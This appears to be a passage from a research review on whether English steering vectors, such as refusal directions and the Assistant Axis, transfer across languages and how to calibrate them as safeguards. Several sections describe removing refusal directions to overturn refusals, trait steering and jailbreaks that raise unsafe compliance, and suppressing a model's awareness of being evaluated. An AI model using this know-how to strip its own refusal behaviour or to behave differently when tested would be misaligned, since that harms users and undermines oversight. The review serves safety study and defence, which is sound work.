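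Which language dominates a model's middle layers depends on its training data. Wu and colleagues found that when Llama 3 processed Chinese text, the English translation of the next word scored higher than the Chinese word itself from about layer 17 to layer 31. In Baichuan 2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, the Chinese translation scored higher in the middle layers when the text was English. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix, had no clearly dominant language there. Its activations were still similar for a sentence and its translation, so a model can have a hub without a dominant language.

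### Moving a concept between languages

The logit lens shows which words an activation resembles, but not how the activation affects the model's output. Researchers test this directly with activation patching. They run a model on two prompts, copy an activation from the first run into the second, and see how the output changes.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used this method on Llama 2 7B in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. Their first prompt asked for a translation of one word from German to Italian, and their second for a translation of a different word from French to Chinese ("book" and "lemon" in their illustration). They copied the activation at the last token, one layer at a time.

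| Layer copied | Output of the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

In layers 12 to 16, the copied activation encoded the output language but not yet the word. The model therefore determines the language and the word at different layers, and researchers can change one without changing the other.

Dumas and colleagues next averaged the activations for one concept over prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the average in place of the word to be translated. The correct Chinese translation became more likely, and the same happened on several other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B. If each language had its own separate version of "book", averaging would have mixed them into something the model couldn't use.

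Dumas and colleagues take this as evidence that the concepts are language-neutral. It is strong evidence against separate concepts for each language, but the shared form could still be close to English. If Llama converted the German, Dutch and Russian words into something like its representation of the English word "book", averaging the resulting representations would work just as well. The experiments also used simple concepts, and Dumas and colleagues note that a word like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, might behave differently.

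In 2025, Anthropic found that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku represents some concepts with the same features in different languages. When researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active. They then replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. The replacement features had to be set to about four times their natural strength for this to work. The shared features also often had stronger direct connections to English output words than to French or Chinese ones, which gave English an advantage.

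The features active in different languages may overlap more as a text goes on. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, compared paired English and French paragraphs and found that the active features overlapped more in the last sentences than in the first. If this preliminary result holds up, an English vector might work better late in a long conversation than on a one-line request, but Jermyn and Gurnee didn't test steering.

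### Close to English, or neutral?

If the shared form is close to English, we should expect three results that we would not expect if it were neutral between languages. Any method of identifying a language from the activations should find English in the middle layers. Vectors from other languages should be more similar to the English vector than to one another. English should also be the best source of steering vectors.

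English is much less prominent when researchers use methods other than the ordinary logit lens. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, examined the same activations in three ways: with the ordinary logit lens, with a "tuned" lens that first corrects for differences between the layer in question and the last one, and with a method that ignores output words and finds the language whose typical activations are nearest. The ordinary lens found considerably more English than the other two. On Llama 3.1, for instance, it still showed a lot of English just past the middle of the network, where the third method already tended to match the activations to the language of the text.

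Some of the English that the logit lens finds comes from the lens itself. A model trained mostly on English may most easily turn a language-neutral meaning into an English word, and the lens would then show English. The tuned lens may show too little English, because it is trained to predict the model's final output, which is in the target language.

Comparisons between vectors also give some support to the idea that these directions are language-neutral. For example, the Assistant Axes of other languages were more similar to one another than to the English one. Steering vectors taken from English worked best for topic words, no better than German or Thai ones for refusal, and poorly for metaphor.

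English may still have a special role as the default output language. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, patched activations between translation prompts in the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B. At layers 15 and 16, an activation from a prompt that asked for English made the model switch to English, whichever sentence the activation came from, and so did an average over many sentences. A sentence's content carried over only from layer 17, and the choice of a specific non-English language was not settled until about layer 24. Two other models went through these stages in the same order.

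This fits Anthropic's results and suggests that the model represents meaning in a largely language-neutral way but expresses it most easily in its main training language. That would help to explain the mixed steering results, because a vector for a particular word would benefit from the bias towards English, while a vector for refusing harmful requests depends more on meaning.

The shared form doesn't work equally well for every model or language. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, compared the probabilities of English and native-language answers to multiple-choice questions across the layers. Small models gave English answers higher probabilities in the middle layers, but Gemma 2 27B gave higher probabilities to answers in the language of the question from layer 22 onwards. This is hard to reconcile with Schut and colleagues'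 finding that Gemma 2 27B routes the most words through English. Both studies used the logit lens, but Schut and colleagues looked for English equivalents of single words, while Lim and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole answers.

If larger models do rely more on separate spaces for each language, English vectors might transfer less well to them. In Gemma 2 9B, Lim and colleagues also found that activations on Yoruba questions stayed separate from those on other languages throughout the network, which fits the weak results of refusal steering in Yoruba. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) also found differences between languages in newer reasoning models. The paper reports that the correct answer to a maths problem emerges over the layers in much the same way in every language, but that activations are closer to those for English in high-resource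 languages.

### Following harm through Sarvam-30B

The most detailed account of how a safety behaviour passes through these stages comes from the August 2026 study by Kompella and Mahajan. Sarvam-30B, their model for Indian languages, has layers numbered 0 to 18 and writes out its reasoning before it answers. It is also a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 128 small networks, called experts, and use only six of them for each token.

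Kompella and Mahajan took 100 harmful requests, each paired with a similar but harmless one, and translated them to get versions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They trained a probe at each layer to identify which of the six languages a text was in. It was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18. Guessing would be right 17% of the time, so the language is harder to detect in the middle of the network but still partly detectable.

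They then computed a harm direction in each language, the same kind of vector that other studies call a refusal direction. At layer 11, the cosine similarity was about 0.90 between the English direction and the Indian-language directions, and 0.95 among the Indian-language directions themselves. But the English vector was at least 50% longer than the others, so the model separates harmful from harmless requests more strongly in English.

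The paired requests make this a fairly demanding test, because harmful and harmless prompts are easy to tell apart when they come from unrelated sources. Balani and Panda (2026) found in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that a harm probe trained on English became far less accurate in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic when the two kinds of prompt looked alike.

Kompella and Mahajan tested whether the harm direction affects behaviour using harmful requests, written in Indian languages, that the model had answered. They added the direction at layer 10 for every token the model wrote.

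| Test | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, harm direction | 65% |
| Harmful requests, random direction of equal length | about 13% |
| Harmless requests, harm direction | 4% |

The result with the random direction shows that disruption explains only a small part of the effect, and the low rate of false refusals shows that the vector didn't make the model refuse everything. But the 65% figure has an error range of 50% to 78%, which implies a sample of only about 43 requests. A separate comparison of layers gives 80% for the same layer and strength, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't specify which language's direction was added, although with similarities of 0.90 or more, the English and Hindi directions should have had much the same effect.

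Sarvam-30B reasoned mostly in Latin script even when responding to a request in an Indian language. The logit lens also showed English words such as "harmful" and "unfortunately" by layer 9. The vector was therefore probably acting on English text much of the time, so the result is weaker evidence about models that reason directly in Hindi or Tamil.

### Where transfer can still fail

In Sarvam-30B, the weak point seems to be the step from recognising harm to refusing. Kompella and Mahajan compared the model's activations at the point of decision when it refused and when it complied. The difference was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.10 or less at every layer. It was also short in the early layers and about six times as long at layer 18 as at layer 11, so most of the refusal develops in the later layers.

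The harm direction must therefore produce refusals indirectly, by influencing later steps. When Kompella and Mahajan added it at layer 10 in a single pass, the logit lens showed refusal words becoming about 5.5 times as likely at that layer, but the increase disappeared before the last layer. The model refused only when they kept adding the direction throughout its response. Each steered token becomes part of the input for later tokens, so small changes can build up.

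The late steps may also differ between languages. For each layer and language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use was most closely associated with harm. They measured each list's overlap with the English one by dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 0.43 at layer 11, equivalent to two lists sharing six of their ten experts (6/14). By layer 18 it had fallen to 0.03, about what chance would produce.

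On this account, an English vector could deliver the harm signal in Punjabi and still fail because the experts that should turn it into a refusal don't do so. Kompella and Mahajan offer this only as a candidate explanation. The overlap could also be low because the choice of experts at layer 18 has little to do with harm in any language. Each list would then be mostly noise, and the lists wouldn't match even if every language produced refusals in the same way. Switching off the experts on the English list and checking whether the model still refuses in Punjabi would help decide between the two explanations.

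Failures after detection, like those on Qwen in Amharic, make up a much larger share of failures in some models than in others. When the steered models tested by Aziz and colleagues still answered harmful requests in low-resource languages, the vector had been applied in 68% of cases on Qwen2.5 7B, 50% on Llama 3.1 8B and 6% on Gemma 2 9B. Improving the step after detection would therefore help Qwen considerably but make little difference to Gemma.

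Another remedy, besides strengthening the harm signal, is to weaken a part of the model that suppresses refusal. In Sarvam-30B, the attention part of the last layer has this effect. When Kompella and Mahajan halved its output, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had been answering. Perplexity rose by 9%, and the model refused only one of 35 harmless requests.

A partial repeat of the analysis used Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model. The model complied with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English. The overlap between experts again peaked in the middle of the network and fell to chance by the end. A late layer of experts also pushed the model towards refusal, but amplifying the experts raised refusals only to 59% before the text became incoherent.

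This check supports the general layout but doesn't test the main steering result. Kompella and Mahajan report no attempt to steer Qwen3 with its harm direction, and they consider the perpendicular geometry specific to each model. Qwen3 also answered without written reasoning, so we can't tell from its results whether refusals generally build up over a response. Sarvam-30B was designed for the languages in the study, so its results are weak evidence about languages that a model barely knows. A more informative test would add an English harm direction to a model that reasons in the target language, and would include languages in which refusal steering has worked poorly, such as Yoruba.

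## Does similarity between two languages' directions predict whether steering works?

Similarity between two languages' directions only loosely predicts whether steering works. High similarity is a good sign, since English refusal vectors steer well in languages such as German and Belarusian, whose native vectors point in nearly the same direction. But an English vector can still work when similarity is low. In Bashkir, the native refusal vector is almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer Ivanova used, yet removing the English vector overturned 81% of refusals.

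Similarity mainly shows whether harmful prompts in a language activate the English direction. Whether steering works depends on how the model responds when researchers push its activations along that direction.

### What a cosine similarity predicts

Yoo and colleagues compared 30 Assistant Axes with the English one. The Spanish axis was the closest, with a cosine similarity of 0.911, and the Swahili axis was the farthest, at 0.378. If the cosine similarity is c, adding an English vector of length 1 to a model's activations moves them c units along the other language's axis and √(1 − c²) units at right angles to it.

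| | Spanish (c = 0.911) | Swahili (c = 0.378) |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along the native axis | 0.911 | 0.378 |
| Movement at right angles to it | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| Strength needed to move 1 unit along the native axis | 1.10 | 2.65 |
| Movement at right angles at that strength | 0.45 | 2.45 |

If only movement along the native axis affects behaviour, the English vector should have 91% of the native vector's effect in Spanish and 38% in Swahili. Steering 2.65 times as strongly in Swahili could make up for the loss, but most of the movement would be in other directions and might damage the text.

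Low similarity should weaken removal even more. If an activation lies entirely along the native axis, removing its English component leaves 1 − c² of it on that axis, where c is the cosine similarity between the two directions. Removal therefore eliminates 83% of it in Spanish but only 14% in Swahili.

These predictions treat the native vector as the correct one, but it may not be. Yoo and colleagues computed the assistant direction in two ways for each language, and the two versions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.77 in high-resource languages and 0.60 in low-resource ones. A similarity of 0.7 between English and another language may therefore be no lower than the similarity between two methods within one language.

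The predictions also assume that movement at right angles to the native axis has no effect and that doubling the push doubles the effect. In the steering test on nine languages, the English axis came within about two percentage points of the native axes on average, much closer than you would expect from a simple reading of the cosines.

### Nearly parallel refusal directions

Wang and colleagues attribute the success of their English refusal vector to the geometry of the languages' refusal directions. They compared each language's refusal direction with the difference in means in every other language, at every layer and at several token positions after the request. Llama 3.1 8B has five such positions, which hold the fixed markers that end the user's turn and begin the assistant's.

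Similarity was consistently high at the position and layer that the source language's vector came from. It peaked around layer 12 in Llama, layers 15 to 19 in Qwen2.5 7B and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma 2 9B.

The paper also plots the activations in two dimensions, with roughly parallel arrows between the harmless and harmful prompts. These plots are weaker evidence, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two hides most of the ways two directions can differ, and a footnote describes the arrows as illustrative.

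### A weak English signal in four African languages

In August 2026, Oppong and colleagues reported a very different result for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They translated harmful questions from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection. Native speakers corrected the translations, then wrote a second version of each question to suit local usage. For example, in a Swahili question about opening a fake bank account, the literal version uses "bandia" for "fake" and the localised one uses "feki".

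For each language, Oppong and colleagues computed the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts at layer 16. They then measured how much of the English difference it preserved:

retained component = (r_en · r_target) / (r_en · r_en) = cosine similarity × (length of r_target / length of r_en)

Here r_en is the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts in English, and r_target is the same difference in the other language. For literal Swahili prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.46 and r_target was 59% as long as r_en, so the retained component was 0.46 × 0.59, or 27%. The means of the harmful and harmless prompts were therefore 27% as far apart along the English direction in Swahili as in English.

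That was by far the highest figure. The table gives the cosine similarity for literal prompts, with the retained component in brackets.

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 0.08 (3.7%) | 0.12 (5.8%) | 0.14 (8.6%) |
| Hausa | −0.02 (−0.6%) | −0.03 (−1.6%) | 0.03 (1.0%) |
| Amharic | 0.07 (2.1%) | −0.15 (−7.4%) | −0.04 (−1.2%) |
| Swahili | −0.15 (−7.4%) | 0.46 (27.3%) | −0.02 (−1.1%) |

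A negative figure means that, on average, harmful prompts were slightly closer to the harmless end of the English direction than harmless prompts were.

A retained component of 27% doesn't mean that an English vector would steer Swahili 27% as well as it steers English. The figure is low partly because the Swahili difference is short, but researchers choose the length of the vector they add when steering. Oppong and colleagues didn't test steering, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

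Localising the prompts changed little. On Llama, the retained component for Swahili went from 27.3% to 27.7%, and within each language the literal and localised vectors had cosine similarities of 0.95 or more. But this is a weak test of whether culture matters. Both vectors were computed by subtracting the same average of harmless prompts, which makes them more alike, and some localised questions differ from the literal ones by only a word or two.

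### Why the measurements disagree

The two studies share two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, so model choice can't be the main reason for the conflict. Layer choice doesn't explain much either. On Qwen, layer 16 is within the range where Wang and colleagues found the highest similarity, yet none of the four African languages exceeded 0.15 there. On Llama, layer 16 is a few layers past the peak, but the one high figure came from Llama.

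Token position could matter more. Wang and colleagues searched for the best position among the markers after the request, while Oppong and colleagues used the final input token. If Oppong's group formatted the prompts as a chat, this token was the last marker, which is one of the two best positions on Llama. If they gave the model the bare question, the token was probably a question mark or a piece of a word, and its activations may reflect the language and wording more than the decision to refuse.

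How well each model handles a language may explain why Swahili stands out on Llama. Native speakers who read the replies found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili. Qwen, by contrast, answered a Twi question in French because it misidentified Twi as Wolof.

Oppong and colleagues argue that models often understand a harmful request but fail to connect it to refusal. Their main example is a Mistral reply that agrees, in Swahili, to find a buyer for stolen goods. But the annotation beside that reply records only "limited understanding", so the model may have understood the request poorly.

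The prompt sets are a more serious problem. Oppong and colleagues took the harmless English prompts from a prompt-safety dataset, the Amharic, Hausa and Swahili ones from collections of everyday instructions, and the Twi ones from a corpus of translated sentences. Each difference in means therefore also reflects differences between datasets.

Differences between the datasets used to compute the vectors can hide a direction that two languages share. Suppose the English and Twi vectors each contain an identical part of length 1 from refusal and a part of length 3 from their datasets, with the dataset parts pointing in unrelated directions. The cosine similarity would be 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, even though refusal works the same way in both languages.

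PolyRefuse has the opposite bias. It contains the same prompts in every language, so any accidental difference between its harmful and harmless prompts appears in every language and makes the vectors look more alike.

Finally, the African-language vectors may be mostly noise, like the Bashkir one, because the models seldom refuse in those languages. Wang and colleagues dropped harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse, but Oppong and colleagues describe no such step. They estimate that their models had only about a 1% chance of starting a reply to the African-language prompts with a standard refusal phrase. The true refusal rate is probably higher, because the estimate includes only a few set phrases, such as "Samahani" ("sorry"). Aziz and colleagues found that Llama refused 39% of harmful requests in Swahili, though they used different prompts.

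Ivanova used the PolyRefuse prompts and the method of Wang and colleagues, which helps separate these explanations. On Qwen2.5 14B, the Belarusian direction was close to the English one, but the Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba directions diverged substantially. Similarity can therefore be low even when the prompts match. The Yoruba result conflicts with that of Wang and colleagues, who include Yoruba among the languages with roughly parallel directions, although they tested smaller models.

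The most likely explanation is that refusal directions are similar in languages where a model often refuses, and that native vectors from languages where it refuses less often capture refusal poorly. The mismatched harmless prompts probably made the African languages' directions look even less similar to the English one than they are. Recomputing the Hausa and Swahili vectors with translations of the same harmless English prompts would show how much of the gap remains.

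### Detecting harm and causing refusal

Whether a harmful prompt activates the English direction is a different question from whether pushing along that direction causes refusal. A little notation makes this clearer. Let ê be the English refusal vector, rescaled to length 1, and consider two other vectors in the target language:

- d is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones.
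- g is the direction in which a small push increases the model's tendency to refuse the fastest.

The English vector detects harm better when ê · d is larger, and a small push along it causes more refusal when ê · g is larger. The cosine similarity between the English and native vectors is ê · d divided by the length of d, so it measures how well the English vector detects harm. It predicts whether steering works only if d and g point in similar directions.

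In an invented example, a model represents each prompt as two numbers and refuses, in both English and Hausa, when the first exceeds 5. Harmful English prompts average (8, 0) and harmless ones (2, 0), so the English vector points along the first number. Harmful Hausa prompts average (2, 3) and harmless ones (2, 1), so the Hausa vector is perpendicular to the English one. Both kinds of Hausa prompt have the same average along the English vector, but adding 4 units along that vector raises the first number from 2 to 6, and the model refuses.

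It also refuses the harmless prompts, because they started at 2 as well. When a vector steers but doesn't detect, adding it to every request makes the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike.

Something similar may have happened on Qwen2.5 7B. Oppong and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only 0.03 between the English and Hausa directions. Yet Godwin Faruna's refusal anchoring with an English vector raised refusals in Hausa by 51 percentage points, though it also made the model refuse half of the harmless requests. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different layers and prompts.

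The two functions can also separate within a single language. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model interpret a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing its judgement of the instruction. The researchers note that others often use the refusal direction to predict harmfulness, as if the two were the same.

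The English Assistant Axis shows the same contrast. Adding it works in other languages, but activation capping also requires accurate measurements along the axis, because it intervenes only when an activation falls below a set threshold. Qwen3-32B's default state fell below the English-calibrated threshold in all 30 other languages, so capping would alter the model's ordinary behaviour in each.

### How well harmful and harmless prompts separate

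Wang and colleagues and Ivanova also measured how distinct the harmful and harmless prompts are in each language, using the silhouette score. For each prompt, a is its average distance to prompts in its own group and b its average distance to prompts in the other group:

score = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The table compares the average score with the rate of compliance with harmful requests before steering.

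| Model | Language | Compliance | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 1.9% | 0.496 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | German | 3.5% | 0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chinese | 11.9% | 0.227 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Korean | 29.2% | 0.253 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
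| Qwen2.5 14B | Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Qwen complies with more harmful requests in languages with poorer separation. On Llama, this pattern holds only when English is compared with the other languages. Yoruba has a higher separation score than German, even though the model complies with most harmful requests in Yoruba and almost none in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba score is inflated because the harmful prompts form a compact group.

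A low score doesn't prove that a model can't recognise harm either, because the score uses distances across all dimensions. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the harmful and harmless groups are 4 units apart in only one of them. The score would be about 0.004, but a classifier that used only that dimension would rank a harmful prompt above a harmless one more than 99% of the time.

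Separation also does not predict how well the English vector works. Separation scores for Bashkir and Tajik are close to zero, but removing the English vector overturned most of the remaining refusals in both languages. Ivanova concludes that geometry and behaviour are "partially dissociated".

Bashkir is the clearest case where similarity fails to predict steering. Its native direction has a cosine similarity of about −0.01 with the English one, so removing the English direction should take away only about 0.01% of the native one. Removal had a larger effect than that predicts, partly because Ivanova measured similarity at layer 30 but removed the vector at every layer, including later ones where the Bashkir signal looks more like the English one.

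But some of the mismatch between similarity and steering could come from damage to the model. Removing the Bashkir vector raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 43.9%, even though the Belarusian vector is close to the English one and the Bashkir vector is nearly perpendicular to it. Wang and colleagues found that removing an unsuitable difference-in-means vector can also reduce refusals. On Llama in English, removing one from layer 3 cut refusals from 99% to 55% but also lowered the score on a science exam from 52.4 to 32.8. Removing the proper refusal vector cut refusals to 2% and left the exam score unchanged.

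### Steering where a probe fails

The best direct comparison of detection and steering across many languages is *The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026). Rahbar trained a probe in each of 17 languages to distinguish correct from incorrect subject–verb agreement in XGLM-1.7B, a small multilingual model. Rahbar then steered the model with each probe's direction and measured how much this increased the model's preference for the correct sentence.

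In Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, the probe did no better than guessing in its own language. Yet steering with a language's own vector worked better than steering with a random one in 16 of the 17 languages, including at least three of these four. On average, a language's own vector multiplied the odds of the correct sentence by about 500 relative to the random vectors. Vectors from other languages multiplied them by about 17, and beat the random vectors in 223 of 272 pairings.

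The probes transferred less well between languages whose grammars differed more (r = −0.66), but Rahbar found no reliable trend of this kind for steering. The trend was significant when the analysis treated all 272 pairings as independent (p = 0.0006), but not when it accounted for the pairings coming from only 17 languages (p = 0.155). Other studies that correlate similarity with steering across many pairs could be misled in the same way, because a few unusual languages can dominate the result.

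Rahbar measured the distance between grammars, not the angle between vectors, and grammatical agreement is very different from refusal. Still, the result shows that a vector can steer effectively in a language even when it is a poor detector there.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, help explain why. They compared directions ranging from a statistically optimised probe to the plain difference in means on three recent models, though they did not compare languages. A good probe gives less weight to dimensions in which texts vary a lot for other reasons. For example, suppose true and false statements differ by (2, 1) on average, with variances of 4 and 0.25 within each group. Dividing each difference by its variance gives a probe direction of (0.5, 4), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.55 with the difference in means.

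For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes ranked a random pair of texts correctly 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference in means. But the best truthfulness probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference in means when both disturbed unrelated text equally. The best sentiment probe steered about as well as the difference in means.

A signal can also be detectable without working for steering. In small tests, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of turning a signal for correct answers into a steering direction, and none consistently made the model answer more questions correctly. The paper also cites earlier work showing that the ordinary angle between a probe direction and a steering direction may not measure how closely they are related.

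### Where similarity does help

Similarity still partly predicts whether steering works. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), researchers steered a model with vectors that represent languages and measured its accuracy on tasks in 12 languages. Average accuracy was 65.9% with a language's own vector, 63.6% with the most similar language's vector, 62.4% with a random vector and 62.1% with the least similar language's vector. We would expect this order if similarity helps, but the most similar language's vector beat a random one by only about one percentage point.

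Liu and colleagues' experiments on figurative language suggest the same conclusion. Removing the part that native vectors shared with other languages made them steer less well, but the remainder still produced more of the intended figure of speech than no steering did in 52 of 88 cases, and less in 28.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in, found that vectors for related languages cluster together. It suggests from this clustering that steering between related languages might need smaller changes, but it did not measure whether this is true.

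Similarity also depends on the behaviour. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared sentiment vectors from single languages with a multilingual one. Even the Javanese one had a cosine similarity to the multilingual vector of 0.937 on a Qwen3 model and 0.970 on a Llama 3.2 model. If the multilingual vector is an average that includes Javanese, these figures overstate the agreement between languages, but probably not by much, because five mutually perpendicular vectors would each have a similarity of only 0.45 to their average. One reason for the contrast with refusal may be that word lists supply the positive and negative examples, so the vector doesn't depend on how the model behaves in Javanese.

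A proper test would compare cosine similarity with the size of the steering effect for one behaviour in many languages, using the same prompts and layer. Separate results for the nine languages in which Yoo and colleagues tested steering would be a start, but with only nine languages, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant.

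## What should be checked before an English vector is used as a safeguard elsewhere?

Calibration is the most important thing to check, because a strength or threshold chosen in English can be wrong in another language even if the vector points in a useful direction there. Developers also need to check each language for false refusals, damaged text and harm to other safeguards.

How much has to transfer depends on the use.

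| Use | Example | What has to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a deployed model | Adding a refusal vector to requests | The effect on behaviour, at a strength that spares harmless requests and fluency |
| Monitoring | Flagging a conversation whose component along a vector crosses a threshold | The gap between safe and unsafe cases, and the position of the threshold |
| Drawing conclusions from English tests | Inferring that a vector controls a behaviour in general | The link between vector and behaviour in languages nobody tested |

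Because a vector can steer in a language where it detects poorly, success at steering doesn't qualify it as a monitor.

The third use, testing a model, is easy to overlook because nothing is deployed. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated and measured how its behaviour changed. If a researcher did this with an English vector on Korean prompts and saw no change, awareness of being tested might not affect the model's behaviour in Korean, or the vector might have failed to suppress that awareness.

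### The activation floor

Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues proposed for the Assistant Axis, depends heavily on calibration. Like the refusal anchoring that Faruna tested in African languages, it raises any activation whose component along the vector falls below a floor and leaves the others unchanged.

Lu and colleagues chose the floor using 912,000 responses in which models answered as themselves or in character. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the components, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. It is also roughly where the ordinary assistant's average response lies. They had to cap several layers at once, using layers 46 to 53 of 64 on Qwen3-32B and 56 to 71 of 80 on Llama 3.3 70B.

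Harmful responses to jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, and scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. Lu and colleagues chose the settings by comparing a range of them on the same tests, so the result may be slightly optimistic.

Yoo and colleagues then checked whether Qwen's English floor suits other languages. For each language, they averaged the activations on answers the model gave as itself. They measured this average's component along the English axis at each of the eight layers, subtracted the layer's floor, and averaged the differences. A negative result means capping would raise the model's default state in that language.

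English was the only language with a positive result. The default states of all 30 other languages lay below the floor, and capping would move those of low-resource languages furthest. Chinese came closest to the assistant pole. The correlation with a language's share of web text was 0.81 even when Yoo and colleagues used only the first 96 tokens of each response, so longer answers in some languages don't explain the pattern.

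The floor was deliberately set close to the English default state, so even a small downward shift puts a language below it. The size of the shortfall and its growth in lower-resource languages therefore matter more than the count of 30.

Yoo and colleagues did not generate text with capping on in these languages, so the effect on users is unknown. Capping might make Swahili jailbreaks harder, or it might act like steering that is always on and change ordinary answers.

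In English, a low component is a useful warning. Lu and colleagues found that the further a model's first answer was from the assistant pole, the more often the model answered a harmful second request (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). But a monitor that uses the English floor as its threshold would tend to raise false alarms during ordinary Swahili conversations, where a low component may reflect only the language.

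### Why calibration fails when the direction transfers

A simple model of the component along a harm vector shows how this can happen:

component = b + k × harm

Here b is the amount a language adds to every activation along the vector, and k is how strongly harmfulness shows up along the vector in that language. Taking a difference in means cancels b, because harmful and harmless prompts share it, but b still affects whether an activation crosses a threshold.

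Suppose harmless English requests have an average component of 2 along the vector and harmful ones average 12, so a developer sets the threshold at 7. If every component is 6 lower in another language, the averages become −4 and 6. The gap is still 10 and the vector separates the requests just as well, but the average harmful request now falls below the English threshold, so the developer would need a lower one, such as 1.

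Activation length can have a similar effect. Qwen3-32B's activations are about 50% longer in Chinese than in Greek. At the same angle to an axis, a component of 25 in Greek would therefore be about 37 in Chinese, and a floor of 30 would raise only the Greek one. The comparison with the capping floor used raw components, so some of the shortfall in low-resource languages may come from shorter activations rather than a less assistant-like state.

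A poorly calibrated safeguard can be worse than none. Aziz and colleagues used a classifier to decide whether to add or remove their pooled refusal vector. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a threshold set on high-resource languages, refusals of harmful Khmer requests fell from 44.8% to 25.3%. Presumably the classifier missed many of these requests, so the method removed the direction that would have helped the model refuse them. After calibration with 64 Khmer examples, refusals rose to 58.2%.

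### Side effects on refusal and other behaviour

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested five steering methods on 18 datasets, but left out adding a refusal vector because this is known to make models refuse everything. That happened in Igala on Llama 3 8B. But the harm vector that Kompella and Mahajan added to Sarvam-30B caused few false refusals at a strength of about 27% of the activations' length.

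The rule for deciding when to steer also matters. Aziz and colleagues trained their own method and an earlier one, AdaSteer, on the same data. Across six low-resource languages, three models refused an average of 52.8% of harmless requests with AdaSteer and 12.7% with the newer method.

A vector for an unrelated trait can also weaken refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits such as sycophancy and openness. On Qwen2.5 14B, steering towards self-awareness raised the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%. Steering against LGBTQ rights increased refusal, and Qwen models then refused more harmless requests too.

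The angle between a trait vector and the refusal direction predicted these effects well. On the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, it accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors under one type of jailbreak. Removing the refusal component from the trait vectors cut their average effect on unsafe answers by only about 15% to 25% on those models.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, had more success by training a direction and then removing it. They trained it so that removing it would restore refusals of harmful requests, keep the intended trait and avoid new false refusals. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew unsafe answers, averaged across several traits and jailbreaks.

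| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal component removed | Trained direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

These three studies used English benchmarks and describe no tests in other languages. The danger could easily be greater in low-resource languages, where harmful requests already have lower components along the refusal vector. A change that leaves the model still refusing in English may be enough to make it comply with a harmful request in Khmer. A developer who adds an English vector against sycophancy should therefore retest refusal in every language the product supports, even though the vector isn't meant to affect refusal.

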